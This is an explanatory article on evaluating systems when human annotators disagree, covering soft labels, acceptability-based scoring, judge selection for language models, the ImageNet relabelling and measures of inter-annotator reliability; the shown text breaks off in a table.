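An average over a whole dataset can hide a trade-off between the items annotators agree on and those they don't. Bazaid and Zubiaga found one in their Arabic YouTube comments, where similar majority-label scores had already hidden opposite errors about sexism. They trained small models on majority labels, on soft labels, and on each annotator's labels separately. Soft labels left the F1 score largely unchanged, but brought the models closer to the annotators on contested comments and further from them on unanimous ones. A moderator who mainly needs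 to catch clear abuse might prefer the model trained on majority labels.

Neither soft labels nor separate predictions for each annotator produced a model that could reliably identify the contested comments. This may be partly because each comment has only three labels. If a community is evenly split on a comment, three people will all agree a quarter of the time. If 90% of the community agrees, three people will disagree 27% of the time. Three labels are therefore only a rough guide to which comments divide a community, and a model that predicted the community's views perfectly would often appear wrong.

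Scoring against majority labels can also change which system wins. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe a 2023 competition on detecting sexism in English and Spanish tweets, with six annotators per tweet. When the organisers scored systems against the distribution of labels, the team that had come first on majority labels dropped to between 14th and 16th.

Collecting 100 labels for every comment would be too expensive for most projects. Baan and colleagues suggest collecting multiple labels for at least a small test set. An evaluator could have three people label most items and 20 or more label a few hundred chosen at random, then use the items with more labels to check whether a system predicts disagreement.

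## Scoring a system by which labels annotators accept

The ten annotators had to pick exactly one label for each of the four replies. This format, called forced choice, records the label each person thought best and leaves out any others they would have found reasonable. But an evaluator often needs to know whether people would accept the label a system gives, including people who would have picked a different one.

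The evaluator asks each annotator to tick every label they consider reasonable. The ticked labels are that person's response set. A label's acceptability rate is the share of annotators whose response set contains it. Acceptability rates needn't add up to one, because a person can accept several labels. Their sum is the average number of labels ticked per person.

Reply D shows what forced choice leaves out. Its counts of 5/0/5 could arise in two very different ways:

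| | Two camps | Everyone accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| Response sets | Five people accept only "refuses", five accept only "answers" | All ten accept "refuses" and "answers" |
| Forced choices | 5/0/5 | 5/0/5, if they pick at random and happen to split evenly |
| Acceptability rates | 0.5/0/0.5 | 1/0/1 |
| Labels that reach a cutoff of 0.6 | None | "refuses" and "answers" |

If there are two camps, half the annotators will reject whichever label the system gives. If everyone accepts both labels, nobody will object to either. The label distribution is (0.5, 0, 0.5) in both cases, so the distance measures for distributions all give the system the same score.

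The cutoff also creates a new problem with the two camps, because no label passes it. The evaluator has to count every answer as wrong, drop the item, or report such items separately. Dropping them would remove the most divisive items from the evaluation, so reporting them separately is usually better.

### Three tests of acceptance

The most lenient test counts a label as acceptable if any annotator chose it. It works with the forced-choice data that evaluators already have. But annotators chose all three labels for reply C, so no system could get C wrong. A single careless annotator can also make a wrong label count as right.

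This test also gets easier as the evaluator collects more labels per item. Suppose 2% of people click on a particular wrong label by accident. At least one person will do so in 18% of groups of ten and 87% of groups of 100, so collecting 100 labels per item would make the test very hard to fail.

With a cutoff on the acceptability rate, one careless annotator out of ten can change a label's rate by at most ten percentage points, which still matters near the cutoff. If half of a population accepts a label, it will reach a cutoff of 0.6 in about 38% of groups of ten annotators, compared with about 3% of groups of 100.

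A vague category is harder to fix, because adding annotators won't help. "Partly answers" could describe many replies. If everyone accepts it on B, C and D, a system that gives every reply this label will pass on three of the four items without distinguishing between them. An evaluator can detect this by scoring a dummy system that always gives the same label, and by reporting how many labels people accept on average. If the dummy does nearly as well as the real systems, the labels need changing.

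The remaining test is to show a label to other annotators and ask whether they endorse it, as in VariErr's second round. This can expose a mistake by the person who chose the label. It can also lead annotators to accept a good label that most of them hadn't thought of. But people tend to go along with suggestions, as Schroeder and colleagues found, so a system that gives a persuasive explanation with each label could gain endorsements without giving better labels. To limit this, evaluators can hide where a label came from and include catch items, such as the label "answers" on reply A.

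### The relabelling of ImageNet

The makers of ImageNet, a collection of photographs that was the main test of image classifiers for most of the 2010s, used a version of the endorsement test. They searched the internet for images of one class at a time and asked people whether that class was present in each image. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) point out in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that a label can look plausible until the annotator sees the alternatives. People had approved "quill" for a picture of a feather boa, and "passenger car" for a school bus.

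ImageNet also gave each image only one label, although many images show several things. A photograph of a desk might contain a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, and a classifier that correctly named one of them would be marked wrong if the label named another. Some of the 1,000 classes were practically duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", so a classifier could only guess which one the label used.

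Beyer and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 images on which researchers test their classifiers. Nobody can consider 1,000 classes for each image, so they used classifiers to draw up a shortlist:

1. They collected proposals from 19 classifiers and added the original label. This gave an average of 13 candidates per image.
2. Five computer vision experts labelled 256 images. By comparing the proposals with the experts' labels, the researchers found six classifiers whose proposals still covered 97% of the correct labels, with only 7.4 candidates per image.
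3. They kept the original label wherever all the classifiers agreed with it. That left 24,889 images for people to check.
4. Five people looked at each of these images beside up to eight candidates at once. They answered "yes" to a candidate if they were 95% sure it was present, "no" if they were 95% sure it was absent, and "maybe" otherwise.
5. The researchers combined the answers with Dawid and Skene's method, applied to each candidate label separately. For animals, which often take expertise to identify, they counted the original label as a sixth annotator.

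The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 images because no label passed for them. Under their new measure, a classifier's top prediction is correct if it is any of the accepted labels for that image.

The change made recent progress look smaller. Among the less accurate half of the classifiers tested, mostly older ones, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 in the more accurate half. Beyer and colleagues also looked at images where a classifier disagreed with the original label and the new labels supported just one of the two. On those images, the best classifiers were right more often than the original labels were.

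Part of the earlier progress came from learning which of several correct labels ImageNet's makers tended to use. Of the images originally labeled "desktop computer", 87% also showed a monitor and 78% a keyboard. A system that picked one of the accepted labels at random would match the original label about 30% of the time. Two leading classifiers matched it 71% of the time, so they had evidently learned the makers' preferences. A test with one label per item gives credit for this skill, although it is useless outside the test.

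For the new labels, the researchers used a method that assumes one hidden truth for each candidate label, because a monitor either is or isn't in the picture. The labels therefore don't record different opinions, and accepting several can make sense even for someone who rejects perspectivism entirely. The approach depends on a good shortlist, since a correct label can't be accepted if nobody proposes it.

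### From response sets to forced choices

ImageNet's annotators judged each candidate separately, but most evaluations of language models use forced choice, including those used to pick a model to act as judge. To pick one, an evaluator has people label a small set of replies, reduces their answers to gold labels, and selects the judge that matches these most often. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this procedure can select a poor judge when people find several labels reasonable for the same reply, a condition they call rating indeterminacy. Their workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, traces this condition to items that lack context and to vague concepts such as "stereotype".

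They set out the mathematics in an earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. On reply D, suppose nobody accepts "partly answers". An annotator then has one of three response sets: only "refuses", only "answers", or both. Let $\theta_R$, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_{RA}$ be the shares of annotators with each set, and let *f* be the share of those who accept both that would say "refuses" if they had to choose. The forced-choice shares, $o_R$ and $o_A$, are

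$$\begin{pmatrix} o_R \\ o_A \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & f \\ 0 & 1 & 1-f \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \theta_R \\ \theta_A \\ \theta_{RA} \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column of the matrix, which Guerdan and colleagues call **F**, shows how often people with a given response set choose each label. People who accept a single label always choose it, so their columns contain only a one and a zero. To get acceptability rates instead, the evaluator replaces both entries in the last column with ones, because someone who accepts both labels counts towards each label's rate.

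If annotators split into two equal camps, each accepting only one label, the response-set shares are (0.5, 0.5, 0). If everyone accepts both labels, the shares are (0, 0, 1). When people who accept both pick at random, *f* is 0.5, and multiplying either set of shares by the matrix gives the same forced-choice shares, (0.5, 0.5).

Guerdan and colleagues prove in general that, even if nobody makes mistakes, an evaluator can recover the response-set shares from the forced choices only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that every response set an annotator may give contains exactly one label. The proof relies on the last column of the matrix being *f* times the first column plus (1 − *f*) times the second. Replacing people who accept both labels with the right mix of people who accept only one therefore leaves the forced choices unchanged. This holds even if the evaluator knows *f* exactly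 and has asked the whole population, so hiring more annotators doesn't help.

The problem grows quickly with the number of labels. Three labels allow seven response sets, and a five-point scale allows 31. For data on a five-point scale with only eight ratings per item, Guerdan and colleagues reduced the scale to two labels, counting a rating of 4 or 5 as positive.

Forced choices set a lower limit on the share of annotators who accept each label, because someone who picks a label presumably accepts it. With counts of 6/4/0 on reply B, at least 60% of the annotators accept "refuses" and at least 40% accept "partly answers". Forced choices don't set an upper limit, because even on reply A, where all ten annotators chose "refuses", all ten might also have accepted "partly answers".

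An evaluator can make a yes-or-no task fully specified by adding a "maybe" option and telling annotators to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. With three labels, the form would need seven options to cover every combination, so it is simpler to let people tick more than one label.

### Four ways to combine the answers

Guerdan and colleagues use the model to compare four ways of combining people's answers, two for each question format. The table shows each one applied to both versions of reply D, with a cutoff of 0.6.

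| Method | What the evaluator keeps | Two camps | Everyone accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | The most common forced choice | Tie | Tie |
| Soft | The share of forced choices for each label | 0.5/0/0.5 | 0.5/0/0.5 |
| Hard response set | The labels whose acceptability rate reaches the cutoff | None | "refuses", "answers" |
| Soft response set | The acceptability rate of each label | 0.5/0/0.5 | 1/0/1 |

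Evaluators measure agreement between people and a judge with accuracy or kappa for hard labels, and with divergences between distributions for soft labels. For hard response sets, they can check whether the judge's label is among the accepted ones, a measure called coverage. A judge allowed to give several labels can inflate its coverage by accepting every label.

For soft response sets, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the squared distance between the judge's acceptability rates and people's, averaged over items. The judge's rates come from asking it repeatedly which labels could reasonably apply. A judge that accepts everything scores badly because it gives a rate of 1 to labels that hardly anybody accepts.

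The ranking of two judges can depend on whether they are scored against forced choices or response sets, even for one item. An example by Guerdan and colleagues fits reply B. Suppose five annotators accept only "refuses", four accept only "partly answers", and one accepts both but chose "refuses".

| | Forced choices: refuses / partly answers | Acceptability rates: refuses / partly answers |
|---|---|---|
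| Annotators | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.5 |
| Judge V | 0.6 / 0.4 | 1.0 / 0.4 |
| Judge W | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.5 |

Judge V matches the forced choices exactly, while W has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.02 from them. An evaluator with forced-choice data would therefore prefer V. But W accepts each label exactly as often as people do and differs only in choosing "partly answers" when it accepts both. V accepts "refuses" every time, although four of the ten people don't. Its squared distance from people's acceptability rates is 0.17, and W's is zero. (Guerdan and colleagues give V's distance as 0.01, because they list 0.6 where the judge's response sets imply 1.0. The ranking is the same either way.)

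### The judge-selection experiment

Guerdan and colleagues tested commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks to find out how much the choice of measure matters in practice. The tasks included deciding whether comments were toxic, whether summaries were fluent or factually consistent, and whether one sentence followed from another. Three tasks had 100 human labels per item, and others had as few as three. They asked each judge about each item ten times in both formats, with one prompt asking for the one option that "best applies" and the other for all options that "could reasonably apply".

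They then considered two uses for the chosen judge. One is filtering, where the judge decides which outputs to block. The other is estimating prevalence, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that are toxic. In both, an output counts as toxic if the acceptability rate for "toxic" reaches a cutoff, which they leave to the evaluator as a policy decision. For filtering, they measured how often the judge's rates led to the same decision as people's rates. For prevalence, they measured the difference between the estimates from the two sets of rates.

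The datasets contained only forced choices by people, so the researchers had to simulate human response sets. They used one number, β, for the probability that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. If a share $o_+$ of people chose the positive label, its acceptability rate is

$$a_+ = o_+ + \beta\,(1 - o_+)$$

For reply B, treating "refuses" as positive and setting β to 0.3 gives 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.72. The researchers didn't know the true value of β for people, so they tried a range of values based on the judges' answers.

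Guerdan and colleagues estimated values of β from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges rating the fluency of summaries. Two judges that agree on which labels are reasonable may therefore make quite different forced choices, and a judge may match people's forced choices partly because it happens to break ties the same way.

In the final version, which covers nine models, judges selected by standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The first version reported 34%, but from a study of five models on one set of online comments. Both figures are the largest gaps found, so they don't show the typical gap. On one of the inference tasks, for example, a forced-choice measure and the prevalence test picked the same best judge.

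On the fluency task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was closest to people's forced choices on one version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Selecting GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimate. In an example that accompanies the published code, Guerdan and colleagues report that the best judge, o3-mini, came fourth under the forced-choice method.

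Simulations with 50 invented judges helped explain the failures. All the measures worked about equally well if the task was fully specified, or if people and judges tended to choose the same label when they found several acceptable. Accuracy and similar measures selected poor judges when people tended to choose one label and judges another. One label per item on a fully specified task was enough to select judges as good as those selected with three labels per item on a task that left people to break ties themselves.

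The experiment strongly supports matching the measure to the intended use, but it doesn't show that response sets are better in general. The researchers defined good performance as agreement about which labels reach an acceptability cutoff, which gives an obvious advantage to a measure that compares acceptability rates. An evaluator who wants to predict how people will vote would define good performance differently, and forced choices might then select the better judge.

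### The assumption that everyone breaks ties alike

Guerdan and colleagues assume that all annotators with the same response set for an item choose from it in the same way, which probably isn't true of real people. For example, among annotators who accept both labels on reply D, clinicians might usually choose "answers" because they notice the dose, while patients might usually choose "refuses" because they notice the opening sentence.

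This does little harm within one fixed group, because *f* can stand for the group's average. It becomes a problem when an evaluator tries to save money by learning the matrix from some people and applying it to others. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that evaluators with a large forced-choice dataset collect both kinds of answer for about 100 to 200 of its pairs and use these to estimate the acceptability rates for the rest. In their simulations, judges selected this way were almost as good as those selected with the true matrix.

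Suppose clinicians supply the pairs, and those who accept both labels always say "answers". Then no clinician who says "refuses" also accepts "answers". If the evaluator applies this pattern to a group of patients who split 5/0/5, the evaluator will conclude that only half of them accept "answers", even though all of them might accept both labels. The people who supply the pairs should therefore come from the same population as the other annotators.

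The experiment also relied on a stronger assumption, that β is the same for every item in a task. With β at 0.3, a comment that nobody called toxic, such as a birthday greeting, would still have an acceptability rate of 30% for "toxic". The assumption is less implausible for the toxicity task, because the researchers chose comments that people disagreed about. But a real set of chatbot replies contains many clear cases like reply A, where people who reject a label are likely to reject it firmly. The simulation also assumed that everyone who chose the positive label accepted only that label.

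Guerdan and colleagues also account for annotators' mistakes, with a second matrix that converts the response set a person would give after careful thought into the one they actually gave. In the simulations, mistakes had little effect on how response-set measures ranked the judges. But the simulated judges' errors were unrelated to people's mistakes. If hurried annotators overlook the content of any reply that opens with an apology, and one judge does the same, that judge will look better than it is.

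Asking real annotators for both a forced choice and a response set on the same items could test all of these assumptions. Until someone does this across many tasks, the 31% depends on a plausible simulation of what people accept. An evaluator who has only forced choices can still repeat the comparison of judges with several values of β. If the same judge wins each time, the missing response sets probably don't matter for that decision. For an evaluator who can manage only one measure, Guerdan and colleagues now recommend the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In an earlier version, they preferred the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the text and one of the captions were inconsistent about which direction worked better.

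### Agreement between sets of labels

When annotators can give several labels, evaluators also need a new definition of agreement. If one person accepts "refuses" and "answers" on reply D and another accepts only "answers", evaluators can score the pair in at least three reasonable ways. Requiring identical sets gives 0. Counting any shared label as agreement gives 1. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared labels by the number of different labels that either person accepted, gives 0.5.

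Counting any shared label as agreement is the most lenient rule, and it can make agreement meaningless. If two people each tick two labels from a list of three, they will always share at least one, even if they tick at random. The problem is smaller with a long list but doesn't disappear. Two people who each pick one of 20 labels at random agree 5% of the time. If each picks two, they share a label 19% of the time. Any correction for chance must therefore account for how many labels people give, and raw overlap shouldn't be compared with agreement from a forced-choice study.

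*ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, describes a dataset of 23.6 billion web pages that a small language model labelled in 12 categories, such as subject and type of page. In each category, a page has a primary label and can also have a different secondary label if both legitimately apply. The company checked whether the boundaries between labels were clear using a modified version of Cohen's kappa, the form of kappa for two annotators. By that measure, the small model came within 3% of the much larger model that had produced its training labels.

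A limit of two labels keeps the form short, but it can cut off part of a response set. Someone who finds all three labels reasonable for reply C would have to leave one out, and that label's acceptability rate would be too low. The order of the labels is still useful because it shows which one is the person's first choice and which is an alternative they accept.

### When the two kinds of score disagree

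If every annotator accepts exactly one label, acceptability rates equal the label distribution, so squared distance from either ranks systems the same way. Rankings can differ when response sets overlap, as they did for judges V and W. Many systems must give a single answer, and rankings can also differ if an evaluator cares only about whether people accept that answer.

Systems X and Y from the earlier comparison on reply B show the second kind of difference. X gives "refuses" a probability of 0.55 and "partly answers" 0.45, while Y always says "refuses". X is much closer to the annotators' 6/4/0 split, but Y can still score higher on acceptability. Suppose the four people who chose "partly answers" also consider "refuses" reasonable, and the other six accept only "refuses". All ten then accept Y's answer. If X picks its answers at random according to its probabilities, an average of 0.55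 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 73% of people accept them.

If a system gives label *k* with probability $q_k$ and a share $a_k$ of people accept that label, the system's score is the average share who accept its answers, $\sum_k q_k a_k$. A system gets the highest score by always giving the most widely accepted label. It gains nothing from representing how people are divided, so this score is a poor choice for anyone who wants to know how they are divided.

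Acceptability scores suit systems that have to act on one answer, such as a filter that blocks a comment or lets it through. They also suit tasks where several answers are fine, such as naming an object in a photograph that contains many. However, someone has to justify the cutoff for acceptability. Distribution scores suit an evaluator who wants to predict a vote or a survey result, or to find the items on which a community is split.

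A label can also have a high acceptability rate when it is nobody's first choice. All ten annotators might accept "partly answers" for reply D, although none picked it. A system that gave this label would get the worst possible score against the distribution and a perfect score on acceptability. The label might be a sensible compromise between two camps, or it might be so vague that nobody can object to it. An evaluator can investigate by asking each annotator for the best label, then for any others that are reasonable. The answers also provide the data for both kinds of score.

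## Checking reliability when disagreement is not an error

Every score for a system, whether it uses label distributions or acceptability rates, depends partly on which people did the labelling. Evaluators usually check the reliability of labels by measuring how often annotators agree. The labels for the four medical replies do badly on that test, since all ten people agreed only on reply A. But an evaluator who wants to know how people divide over each reply needs another test, because a population can disagree a great deal and still divide the same way each time it is asked.

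### Agreement corrected for chance

The simplest measure is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label, but people can score well on it without looking at the items. In an example from Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, two people each roll a die for every picture, say it shows a guitar only if they roll a six, and agree 72% of the time.

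Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement between two annotators and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

To find $P_e$, the evaluator multiplies the two annotators' overall rates of using each label and adds the results. For the dice rollers, $P_o$ and $P_e$ are both 0.72, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement below chance gives a negative number. Discourse and dialogue researchers had been using several statistics that were hard to interpret or compare. In *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996), Carletta urged them to adopt kappa from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in the social sciences.

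Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number of annotators, as James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures. If *n* people label each item and $n_{ij}$ of them choose label *j* for item *i*, the agreement on that item is the share of pairs of people who chose the same label:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

Ten people form 45 pairs.

| Reply | Refuses / partly answers / answers | Pairs that agree | Agreement |
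|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 / 0 / 0 | 45 | 1.000 |
| B | 6 / 4 / 0 | 21 | 0.467 |
| C | 4 / 3 / 3 | 12 | 0.267 |
| D | 5 / 0 / 5 | 20 | 0.444 |
| Average | | | 0.544 |

Chance agreement is the sum of the squared overall shares of the labels, which is 0.625² + 0.175² + 0.2² = 0.461. Kappa is therefore (0.544 − 0.461)/(1 − 0.461), or about 0.15.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

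$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can handle missing labels, and on a rating scale it can count a large disagreement more heavily than a small one. For the four replies, $D_o$ is 0.456. $D_e$, the share of mismatched pairs among all 40 labels regardless of reply, is 0.553. Alpha is therefore about 0.18, slightly higher than kappa because it corrects for the small number of labels.

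Evaluators often interpret these numbers with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. It calls values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". On this scale, agreement on the four replies is slight. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) say in *Cross-replication Reliability* that journals typically expect at least 0.6, but they consider such a fixed threshold unreasonable for subjective tasks with annotators from many backgrounds.

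Kappa also depends heavily on which items the evaluator includes. If the same ten people labelled four more replies and all chose "answers" for each, kappa would rise from 0.15 to 0.57, even though their labels for A, B, C and D stayed the same.

### When one label dominates

Kappa can be very low even when annotators nearly always agree. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots help professionals breach their codes of ethics. Three specialists rated how plausible the test requests were for the profession, and one label accounted for 98.2% of these ratings. Kappa was 0.000, even though the two specialists who agreed least still gave the same rating 94.9% of the time.

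Kappa is exactly zero whenever one of two annotators gives every item the same label, because the observed agreement and the chance agreement both equal the other annotator's rate of using that label. The published figures fit this explanation. If one of the three specialists had supplied nearly all the exceptions, on 5.1% of the items, the main label would have accounted for 98.3% of the ratings.

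Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess individual criticisms from reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two scientists independently assessed the criticisms of 27 papers. On whether a criticism was correct, they produced these figures:

| Criticisms written by | Number | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
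|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| AI systems | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |

Raw agreement differs by only three percentage points, but kappa is almost four times as high for the AI systems' criticisms.

Both papers rely mainly on Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently. With *K* labels and overall shares $p_k$, it uses

$$P_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

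AC1's chance agreement becomes small when one label dominates, whereas kappa's becomes large. On the four medical replies, AC1 is 0.38, so agreement on the same labels is "fair" by AC1 but "slight" by kappa.

Still, an evaluator shouldn't dismiss a low kappa as a quirk of the formula. If both scientists in each pair rejected about the same share of the criticisms, the figures for human reviewers imply that at least one scientist rejected about 98 of the 568 criticisms, but both rejected only about 11. So they agreed that most criticisms were correct but hardly agreed on which were wrong. The high AC1 is reassuring if the labels are used to estimate the overall quality of reviews, but the low kappa is a useful warning for anyone who wants to filter out the bad criticisms. Publishing the full table of who gave which label, beside the coefficients, would give readers the information they need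 for either purpose.

### The argument from low agreement

Many researchers treat low agreement as a reason to reject a set of labels. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If annotators disagree, other annotators would have produced different labels.
2. Labels that depend on who happened to produce them are unreliable.
3. Unreliable labels can't be valid, so they can't be a good measure of anything.

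Unofficial Google Data Science illustrates the last step with a bathroom scale. If the scale shows a different weight each time the same person steps on it, it isn't measuring weight well. Consistency alone isn't enough, because a scale can be wrong by the same five pounds every time.

Krippendorff developed the argument for content analysis. *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* explains that the problem is so pressing there because texts and social interactions are hard to measure physically. Researchers therefore need human coders, whose individuality leads to errors that mechanical instruments don't usually make. As Reidsma and Carletta recount in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Krippendorff observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tend not to be significant if reliability is below 0.8. Language technology researchers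 turned this into a rule that 0.8 guarantees good data and 0.67 is tolerable.

A formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 shows why noise has this effect. If two variables have reliabilities $R_x$ and $R_y$, the correlation a researcher observes is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

A true correlation of 0.5 shrinks to 0.4 if both reliabilities are 0.8, and to less than 0.1 if both are 0.15. But the formula assumes that errors are random. Krippendorff's rule made the same assumption, and he advised analysts to look for patterns in the disagreement.

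Reidsma and Carletta tested what happens when that condition fails. They generated 3,000 artificial items with known labels, then simulated annotators whose error rates gave kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the resulting labels and tested it on the remaining items against both the annotators' labels and the true ones.

When the mistakes were random, much of the noise did not affect the network, even when kappa was very low. The network was more accurate than it appeared, because some of its correct answers counted as wrong against the annotators' mistaken labels. When annotators overused one label instead, the network learned to overuse it too. At lower kappa, its measured accuracy was then higher than its real accuracy. If the items' features were only weakly related to their true labels, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8.

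A kappa of 0.8 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good training data. Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether one annotator's labels predict another's on only the items where the two disagree. The result needs careful interpretation because the labels on those items can't match. With only two labels, each annotator's choice always reveals the other's, so the test can't distinguish a pattern in the disagreements from noise.

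Their simulation had one true label per item, so every disagreement was an error. In descriptive annotation, a pattern in the disagreement may be what the evaluator wants to find. If five people call reply D a refusal because of how it opens, and would do the same for similar replies, their disagreement with the other five is systematic but isn't necessarily a mistake. The argument from low agreement still holds for prescriptive annotation, where ten people applying the same rule should reach the same answer.

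### Reliability of a distribution

In descriptive annotation, the argument's second step doesn't follow from its first. Other annotators would have given different individual labels, but the evaluator is measuring the percentage of people who give each label. A finding that 60% of people see reply B as a refusal is reliable if a fresh sample from the same population would give about the same percentage.

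Kappa can help to predict whether that will happen. For a yes-or-no question, let $p_i$ be the share of the population that would say yes to item *i*, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average of these shares. With annotators drawn at random for each item, kappa estimates

$$\kappa = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}$$

This is the proportion of the variation in individual labels that comes from differences between items. A low kappa means that one person's label reveals little about the item, but the evaluator can average the labels of many people. If two separate groups of *m* annotators label the same items, the expected correlation between the groups' shares is approximately

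$$r_m = \frac{m\kappa}{1 + (m-1)\kappa}$$

Psychologists know this as the Spearman–Brown formula. With a kappa of 0.15, the correlation is about 0.65 for groups of ten and 0.95 for groups of 100. In Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment, the people who gave their personal opinions had a kappa of only 0.20. If 20 of them labelled each post, the formula predicts that the share choosing each label would have a correlation of about 0.83 with the share in another group of 20. Labels with agreement far below the usual threshold can therefore produce quite reliable distributions.

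A stable distribution doesn't prove that annotators did their job. If everyone clicked at random, each of the three labels would get about a third of the votes on every reply, and a second group of random clickers would closely reproduce those shares. But the shares wouldn't differ between replies in any consistent way, so the correlation between the two groups' shares would be close to zero. An evaluator should therefore check both that the two groups produce similar shares and that the same replies get high shares in each group. Neither check shows whether people hold settled views. For that, the evaluator needs to measure test-retest consistency, which is how often the same people give the same labels when asked again.

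### Halves, new pools and intervals

The easiest check is to split the existing annotators into two random halves, calculate each item's label distribution in each half, and compare them. Chance affects the result of any single split, so the evaluator should repeat this many times and average the results. If the same people labelled many items, the evaluator should split the people rather than the individual labels. Otherwise one strict annotator's labels will end up in both halves and make them look more alike than two separate groups would be.

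Ten annotators are too few for an item like reply B to pass this test. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten people for one half. In 132 of them (52%), the share who said "refuses" differs between the halves by at least 40 percentage points, and the halves would give B different gold labels. The majority vote on B is therefore no more reliable than the distribution, although it looks more definite.

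Each half has fewer annotators than the full group, so this test underestimates the full group's reliability. If the test uses a correlation, the evaluator can correct for this with the Spearman–Brown formula. For example, if the halves correlate at 0.5, the estimate for the full group is 2 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

Two halves of one annotator group still share that group's peculiarities, such as living in one country or using one crowdsourcing site. A stronger test is to have a new pool of people label the same items, as Nie and colleagues did with a second hundred annotators for part of ChaosNLI. Wong and colleagues' cross-kappa, $\kappa_x$, compares the two pools. It uses the same kind of formula as kappa, but compares each label only with labels from the other pool.

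Two pools whose own members often disagree will also have a low cross-kappa, even if one replicates the other perfectly. Wong and colleagues therefore divide it by the geometric mean of the two pools' own kappas:

$$\text{normalised } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x}{\sqrt{\kappa_X\,\kappa_Y}}$$

A result of 1 means that people agree with the other pool as much as with their own. Wong and colleagues applied the method to 4 million judgements that annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur made about facial expressions in videos.

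| Emotion and cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised cross-kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness: Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe: Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment: Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Awe has the worst labels in the table by the usual scale, and contentment has fairly good ones. But the pattern of judgements for awe in Mexico City partly matched the pattern in Kuala Lumpur, while the patterns for contentment didn't match at all. People within each city agreed about which faces looked contented, but they picked different faces from people in the other city. An evaluator who recruited in only one city would have missed this. A confidence interval wouldn't have revealed it either, because it covers only the chance of drawing different people from the same population.

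Normalised cross-kappa works much like a correlation between the two pools' average labels, so it can be high even when one pool applies a label more often than the other. If a second pool were 20 percentage points less likely than the first to call each reply a refusal, averaging 40% instead of 60%, their normalised cross-kappa would still be about 0.92. An evaluator who reports percentages should also compare the two pools' percentages directly.

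Confidence intervals show how precise each share is. A true share of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.155 with ten annotators and 0.049 with 100. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88% for six annotators out of ten, and from 50% to 70% for 60 out of 100.

For more complicated measures, such as cross-kappa, Unofficial Google Data Science recommends the bootstrap. The evaluator repeatedly draws a new set of the same size from the existing data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the measure each time to see how much it varies. Like the sampling-error formula, the bootstrap wrongly shows no uncertainty for a unanimous item such as reply A, for which the exact method gives a range of 69% to 100%.

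How many annotators are enough depends on what the evaluator is measuring. For measures of polarisation, meaning how far annotators split into opposing camps, *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found little improvement beyond about 20 annotators per item, though some variability remained even with very large numbers of them. An evaluator who wants to publish the share of annotators who gave a particular answer may need more than 20, because at that number a share of 60% has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

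### More items or more annotators per item

With a fixed budget, every extra label for one item means one fewer for another. Suppose an evaluator can afford *N* items with *K* labels each, and a different random group of people labels each item. The variance of the overall refusal rate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{N} + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{NK}$$

The second term depends only on the total number of labels, *NK*, while the first shrinks as the evaluator adds items. One label per item is therefore best for estimating an overall rate, but the evaluator learns almost nothing from it about how people split on that item. The table shows this trade-off for 1,000 labels, assuming the refusal shares of the four medical replies are typical.

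| Items | Labels per item | Standard error of the overall refusal rate | Standard error of one reply's share, if it is 60% |
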